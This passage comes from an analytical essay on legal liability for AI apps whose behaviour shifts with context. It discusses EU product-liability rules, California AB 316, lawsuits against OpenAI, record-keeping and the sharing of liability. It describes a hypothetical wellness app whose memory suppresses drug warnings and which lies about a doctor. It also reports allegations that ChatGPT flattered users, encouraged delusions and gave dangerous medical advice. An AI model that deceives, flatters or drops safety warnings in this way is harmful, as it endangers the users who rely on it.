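Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider all the circumstances, including its design and technical features. A memory that suppresses drug warnings is a technical feature, so it hardly matters to that decision whether anyone calls it learning.

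The label could matter more for dates. If continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the recitals treat the result as newly supplied on the day of the change. An app launched in August 2026 would start out under the old law, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. A memory that changed the app enough in 2027 could bring it under the new law and restart the ten-year period in which people can sue. But a memory changes a little every day, so it would be hard to name the date. The Directive also relies on product-safety rules to decide what counts as a substantial modification, and Nannini and colleagues found that gradual drift does not fit the test in those rules, so an injured person would be unwise to depend on this route.

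### California's ban on one defense

California has addressed Matthias's argument directly. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, created by AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to a legislative analysis for the California Legislature, the concern was that companies might claim an AI system was an independent force, which in ordinary injury law can break the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm.

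AB 316 removes the defense that a machine acted alone, so the owner of the wellness app could not escape responsibility for the memory note by saying that the agent wrote it. The owner could still argue that the note did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself, and it leaves disputes over foreseeability to the courts.

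American law also leaves open whether an AI agent is a product or a service, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. This matters because strict liability mostly applies to products. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the usual product defects as manufacturing errors, dangerous designs, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A bad memory note makes one copy of the app differ from the rest, as a manufacturing error would, but courts look at the product as it was when it was sold, and the memory was still empty then. The injured user would do better to challenge the design that lets a saved note override a drug warning.

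### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Real cases raise many of the same issues, though the claims below are allegations unless a court has ruled on them. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that over several months ChatGPT went from helping with schoolwork to discussing suicide with him, gave him information about methods, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also blame design choices, including stored memory and a tendency to flatter. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

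OpenAI's statement about long conversations, published the month the Raines sued, shows that the company recognized the general weakness by that date. It does not establish what the company knew in April, when Adam died, or that this weakness caused his death.

Other families have filed similar suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases on December 1. A few weeks earlier, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described relatives who were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

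Two lawsuits resemble the wellness app more closely. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. To learn whether context affected the replies in either case, a court would have to compare them with ChatGPT's replies to the same questions from people with no chat history.

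On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe and trustworthy when they were harmful. Among other things, they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to keep users engaged and dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

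A claim about misleading safety statements avoids part of the causation problem. The Raines have to connect particular conversations to one death, while the states can rely on patterns across many users because their main argument is about what OpenAI told the public. A company that promised safety without mentioning long conversations could have trouble defending against such a claim even if its tests on short ones were all accurate.

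### The evidence disappears with the context

All five versions of the wellness app end with the same sentence on the user's screen. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know which weights were running that day, along with the system prompt, the retrieved pages, the memory notes, the conversation and the sampling settings. The investigator can then replay that context with and without each part, unless the developer has retired the model and deleted its weights.

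The user probably has only screenshots. These would show months of complaints about nagging and the lie about the doctor, but not the owner's instruction to avoid warnings or the note in memory. So if injured people have to rely on what they can see, most of their evidence may count against them.

Under the Product Liability Directive, once claimants have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents that it has to compile for the purpose. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product lacked logging that the law required. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut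 each of these presumptions.

But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems, and the wellness app is probably not one of them, so its owner could delete every context after 30 days and have little left to disclose. The injured person generally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. Deleting quickly might therefore help the owner, unless the court decides that the missing records have made proof excessively difficult.

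Storage is not the main obstacle. If each of the app's ten thousand users has one conversation a day, and each context holds 40,000 tokens at about four bytes per token, a year of complete records takes up

10,000 × 365 × 40,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 580 gigabytes

which fits on a single ordinary disk. The trouble is what the records contain. They would hold years of complaints about pain, loneliness and family quarrels, which thieves could steal and lawyers could demand. The Directive lets a defendant request evidence from the claimant too, so someone who sues over one bad reply might have to hand over the whole relationship.

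One compromise is to store the owner's records separately from the users'. The owner can keep system prompts, filter settings, software versions and the rules for saving memory for ten years or more, since these contain nothing about users. The app can encrypt each user's messages and memory notes with a key that only the user holds, while the owner keeps a hash to prove that nobody altered them. After an injury, the user can decide whether to unlock their records. This would have revealed the owner's instruction without revealing anyone's health information. However, users lose keys, and the family of someone who has died may be unable to open the only record of what happened. A user could leave a second key with a relative or a trusted third party, though this would give up some privacy.

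Courts also need a fair rule for missing records. A presumption against the owner makes sense if the owner never recorded the system prompt, which would have taken almost no effort, but less sense if the owner deleted a conversation at the user's request.

### Who should pay first

Lawmakers could make developers primarily liable. A few companies train the most capable models, and only they can change the weights. A developer that reduces its model's tendency to drop warnings protects the users of every app built on it. Developers can also afford insurance and large payments, so an injured person who wins in court is more likely to be paid. But a developer that has to pay for harm caused by any operator's prompt will want to control those prompts. It might read operators' conversations, and it might charge health services much more or ban them. Careless operators would also have less reason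 to improve.

The best argument for making operators primarily liable is that they control how the model is used. The operator writes the system prompt, chooses the memory software, allows web search and can see how people use the product. For four of the five sources, the operator could have reduced the danger without the developer's help. Operators who expect to pay damages would also look for models that resist harmful context, which gives developers a commercial reason to build them. Operator liability works badly when the operator has little money or goes out of business, and when the fault lies in weights that the operator can't inspect.

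Under joint liability with rights of recovery, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two settle their shares afterward. The Directive takes this approach when both are liable. Suppose the user's losses are €200,000, and a court later finds the owner 70 percent responsible and the developer 30 percent. The user can collect €200,000 from the owner, which then recovers €60,000 from the developer. If the owner is bankrupt, the user can collect everything from the developer, which must also bear the owner's €140,000 share.

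This arrangement suits behavior acquired in context because the user doesn't have to work out whether a prompt, a note or the weights produced the reply. The companies have the records and expertise to argue about that, and each has a reason to keep good logs, because without them it will struggle to show that the other was at fault. The drawbacks are a second round of litigation and the unfairness of making one company pay the other's share when the other is insolvent.

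Contracts could also undo much of the sharing of liability. The Directive bars companies from limiting what they owe the injured person, but it mostly leaves claims between companies to national law. A large developer may be able to require every app owner to cover its losses. The owner would then ordinarily bear the whole €200,000, and the developer would pay only when the owner couldn't. To keep developers working on the weaknesses that only they can fix, lawmakers would have to limit such clauses, at least for defects in the weights. The Directive currently does the opposite in one case, by allowing small software companies to agree that the maker of the finished product will not recover from them.
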